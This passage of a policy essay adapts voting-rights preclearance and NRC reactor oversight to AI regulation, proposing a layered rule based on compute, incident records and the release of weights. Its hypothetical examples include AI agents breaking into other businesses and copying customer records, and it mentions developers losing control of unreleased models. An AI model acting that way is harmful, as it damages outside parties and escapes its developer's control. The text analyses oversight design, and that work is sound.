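The arrest test compares a rate with a share of the population, which makes sense only if "rate" means the group's share of arrests. On that reading, a county qualifies if a group makes up 15 percent of its voting-age citizens and 35 percent of its arrests.

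The dissimilarity index shows what percentage of a group would have to move for it to be spread across neighborhoods in the same way as another group:

index = 100 × ½ × sum over neighborhoods of |share of group A living there − share of group B living there|

Suppose a town has two neighborhoods. One holds 80 percent of its Black residents and 25 percent of its white residents, and the other holds the rest. The index is 100 × ½ × (0.55 + 0.55) = 55, so the town needs approval even if nobody has ever proved a voting violation against it.

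The first two tests are record triggers. The other two measure social conditions instead of power or size, so they aren't capacity triggers in the strict sense. But they serve the same purpose, since they cover places with clean voting records using figures that officials can look up.

Accepting either trigger reduces misses and increases false alarms. Suppose a record test misses 50 percent of dangerous parties, a statistical test misses 40 percent, and their errors are independent. A rule that accepts either test would miss 20 percent. If the tests wrongly cover 10 and 20 percent of harmless parties, that rule would wrongly cover 28 percent. A rule that requires both tests would wrongly cover only 2 percent but miss 70 percent of dangerous parties.

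If New York State's civil rights bureau misses its deadline, the change takes effect, but if a local government applies to a court instead and the court doesn't answer within 60 days, the change stays blocked. The bureau has 15 days to review a polling place change, with one possible extension of 20 days. For most other changes it has 55 days and can take two extensions of 90 days each. That adds up to nearly eight months, in which an AI developer might release two new models.

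For AI, this design would add little to a strict compute rule. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both disclosed incidents in 2026, would already need approval because of the size of their models. The record test would matter only for developers below the compute threshold.

### Review certain actions, whoever takes them

Preclearance can also depend on what a party wants to do. MALDEF, a Latino civil rights organization, proposed this for voting after *Shelby County*, as a limited complement to a formula based on history. MALDEF's *Hearing on Oversight of the Voting Rights Act* (2021) warns that some officials will make bad changes in the hope that nobody sues, because civil rights groups can't afford to challenge every one. The U.S. Senate's *John R. Lewis Voting Rights Advancement Act of 2025* (2025) combines this idea with the rolling formula for places with bad records. Those places would have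 to submit all their voting changes, and every other state and locality would have to submit seven kinds.

Several of the seven depend on a population test, called the 20 percent test here. An area passes if two or more racial or language groups each make up at least 20 percent of its voting-age population. Tribal lands pass if a single language minority makes up at least 20 percent.

| Change | Where it would need approval |
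|---|---|
| Adding at-large seats, or replacing single-member districts with at-large or multi-member seats | Places that pass the 20 percent test |
| Moving a locality's borders so that one group's share of its voting-age population falls by at least 3 points | Places that pass the 20 percent test |
| Redrawing election districts | Places where a group other than the largest makes up at least 15 percent of the voting-age population and has grown by at least 20 percent in a decade |
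| Demanding stricter proof of identity | Everywhere |
| Cutting voting materials in other languages but not in English | Everywhere |
| Closing, merging or moving polling places, cutting Sunday voting, or banning food and drink for people in line | Census tracts that pass the 20 percent test |
| Adding new grounds or data sources for removing voters from the rolls | Places that pass the 20 percent test, if the change would fall disproportionately on a group above 5 percent of the voting-age population |

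The Brennan Center's *The John Lewis Voting Rights Advancement Act* explains that the bill covers these changes because they are so often discriminatory. An Ohio county that could move a polling place without approval in 1970 would need it in many neighborhoods under the bill. The Attorney General would have 60 days to object, and any aggrieved citizen could sue to enforce the requirement.

This design doesn't label any state an offender, which should make it easier to defend against the equal-sovereignty argument. It also avoids the self-erasing record, because good behavior doesn't remove an action from the list. But officials can look for a method that isn't on the list, as they did before 1965. The population tests also leave gaps. A tract that is 90 percent Black and 10 percent white fails the 20 percent test, so a county with a clean record could close the tract's polling place without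 approval.

The clearest AI equivalent is publishing a model's weights, because a developer can't recall them. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, already counts releasing weights as a "substantial modification" if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer must then publish a report by the time of release. A preclearance version would make the developer wait for an answer before releasing the weights. It would also need a counterpart to the population tests, such as a compute threshold, or it would cover even students who upload small models.

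Automating AI research is a harder case because abilities could grow faster than people can check them if AI systems design and run the experiments that produce their successors. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders for more examination of models before companies use them internally as well as before release. The July FRONTIER Act comes closest to covering internal use. It includes required summaries of internal risks and emergency orders that could also restrict such use, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan.

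To turn this into preclearance, a legislature would need to define the event that requires approval. It could require developers to get approval before they let an AI system start training runs of more than, say, 10²⁴ operations without a person signing off on each one. A company could satisfy that rule by having an employee click "approve" without reading anything. Outsiders would also find such a change much harder to notice than a closed polling place.

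### A layered rule for AI

Under the rule sketched here, size determines who must report, and conduct determines who must wait for approval before a release. The rule also requires review of one irreversible action, no matter who takes it. Its numbers are illustrative.

| | Light duties | Full review | Weight review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, or spend more than $500 million a year on AI development | Any developer, of any size, after one proved serious incident | Anyone publishing the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
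| Duty | Register, publish a safety framework, keep training records, hire an outside auditor every year | Get approval before each release, and before resuming the activity that went wrong | Get approval for that model |
| Deadline for the agency | None | 45 days, after which silence means approval | 45 days, after which silence means refusal |
| End | When the developer no longer meets either test | After a clean period | When the agency decides |

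The light duties can start at the lower European compute threshold because they cost little. The design avoids the gaps in the July FRONTIER Act by requiring a developer to meet only one of the two tests, not counting spending on security and evaluation, and letting the agency raise or lower both numbers.

If an AI system entered an outside organization's computers without permission, the developer running it, whatever its size, would have to report the intrusion within 72 hours of learning of it. The intrusion would be a serious incident if the system took, changed or destroyed anything there, or if the developer missed the deadline or lied to the agency about it. The sample record rule required two intrusions because it counted harmless ones. One is enough here, because a harmless intrusion counts only if the developer failed to report it honestly and on time.

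The agency would have 30 days to decide whether a serious incident had happened. Its finding would take effect at once and stay in effect during an appeal, which a separate panel would have to decide within another 30 days.

A developer that reported an incident on time would leave full review after 12 months without another serious incident, and one that concealed an incident would leave after five years. In both cases, an outside auditor would first have to confirm that the developer's monitoring would have caught a new incident. The agency could make extra inspections for a year after the developer left full review.

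The two rules for when the office doesn't answer follow New York's. The office's delay shouldn't block an ordinary release, which the developer can usually withdraw, but it also shouldn't allow the permanent release of a powerful model. Reviewers of published weights should assume that somebody will remove the model's safeguards, and modified copies of an approved model would then need no new review.

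### Three developers under the rule

| Developer | Compute threshold alone | Record trigger alone | Layered rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| New entrant, no record | Review of every release | Nothing | Light duties, and review if it publishes its weights |
| Large, clean record | Review of every release | Nothing | The same as for the new entrant |
| Small, bad record | Nothing | Full review | Full review |

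Suppose a startup trains its first model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which would cost about $160 million at the rental price used earlier. It would have to register and publish a framework, but it could sell access to the model whenever it liked. To publish the weights, it would have to apply and wait up to 45 days.

The rule would not stop this startup from causing a disaster with a model it kept on its own servers, but the regulator would at least know that the company existed and what precautions it had promised. A legislature could reduce the risk by sending a random tenth of such releases to full review. Nine in ten would still not get one, so a legislator who thinks a first failure could be catastrophic has good reason to prefer full review of every model above the threshold.

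The large developer spends $6 billion a year and releases four models. If a compute threshold required a 45-day review before approving each one, its releases could be delayed by a total of 180 days a year. Under the layered rule, they would not be delayed unless it published weights. Suppose one of its agents then copied a supplier's customer records, and the company reported it the next day. It would need approval for each release over the next 12 months, which could mean 180 days of delay. A clean record would therefore be worth a good deal of money to it.

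The small developer has 40 employees and modifies a downloaded model. Its agents have twice broken into other businesses and copied files. A system built like the NRC's would never inspect this company if the compute threshold decided whom to inspect, because the company's own training uses perhaps 10²³ operations. The layered rule would cover it after the first break-in.

Enforcement would be harder, though. The agency would probably hear about the break-in from the victim, because a company this size has no auditor to notice it. A forty-person company could also reopen under a new name, so the record would have to follow the owners. A 45-day wait could ruin a company that updates its product every week, so the agency could limit review to updates that let the software act on outside systems.

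### Objections and replies

**Complexity.** A layered rule would add to the several sets of rules AI developers already face. CSIS notes that New York sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while deadlines in California and the EU's code of practice vary with severity. Graded systems also tend to grow. The NRC's manual chapter on its five columns runs to more than 40 pages, with worked examples of when a finding begins and ends.

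Most of that detail is for officials, however. A reactor's owner can look up its column on a public website. Under the layered rule, a developer could determine its status from three facts: whether it has crossed either size threshold, whether it has a serious incident on file, and whether it wants to publish weights. Congress could also let a single incident report satisfy every state's reporting requirement.

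AI regulators have almost no experience, while the NRC has decades of it. But even an established agency can change course quickly. An executive order set off 27 rulemakings at the NRC, which also "rebaselined" its reactor oversight. In September 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter asking whether the agency had properly evaluated the combined effect of its current reforms.

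The layered rule at least needs fewer reviewers. The forecast described earlier implies about 34 new models above 10²⁶ operations in 2028. If each review takes one person a year, reviewing every model would take 34 people. The layered rule would take 13 if two developers with four releases each are under full review and five others publish weights. Fees could pay for the reviewers, as the July FRONTIER Act provides for its registration system, but they don't protect an agency from leaders who want it to do less.

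If reporting an incident can lead to a year of review, developers have a reason not to report it. The advocates who wrote to the Senate in September said that companies had already been less than fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

The NRC has faced the same problem. In 2017, a single White finding moved a reactor to Column 2 and brought extra inspection (NRC, 2017). Since May 2026, a White finding for a problem the plant discovered itself has left the reactor in Column 1. The owner must still analyze the cause and fix it, and inspectors review the analysis later. Yellow and Red findings still count no matter who discovers the problem. The change is too recent to show whether owners now report more.

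The layered rule borrows this approach by not counting a harmless intrusion that the developer reports on time. A serious one brings 12 months of review if the developer reports it, and 60 if the developer hides it and it comes out. If the chance of it coming out is p, hiding it brings an expected p × 60 months, so reporting is the better choice when p is above 20 percent. If the penalty for concealment were only 24 months, p would have to be above 50 percent, so the rule needs the long penalty. Rewards for whistleblowers would help by raising p.

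Confidentiality could also encourage reporting. The July FRONTIER Act would let only officials with a specific need to know see incident reports. As in California, though, the public couldn't check whether developers were treated evenly. The NRC publishes each reactor's column but withholds some security details, and an AI agency could likewise publish each developer's status and the reason for it.

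The NRC stations inspectors at reactors, and they can often tell whether the owner found a problem first. Without government staff inside the labs, an AI agency would have to rely on the developer's own logs to establish when the developer learned of an intrusion, and this difference will be hard to overcome.

Oversight could entrench large firms because its fixed costs fall hardest on small companies. If registration, auditing and reporting cost $3 million a year, that is 0.05 percent of spending for a developer with a $6 billion budget and 1 percent for one with $300 million. Rep. Franklin has defended the July FRONTIER Act by saying it leaves out "startups and innovators," Ripon Advance reported, but startups lose that protection once they train a model large enough to compete.

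A layered rule would treat new companies better than preclearance for every large model would. A new company with a clean record would pay for an audit but could release a hosted model without waiting, while an established rival under full review would have to wait. Large firms could still bear delays and legal fees more easily. A legislature could offset part of that advantage by having the agency pay for a new company's first audit.
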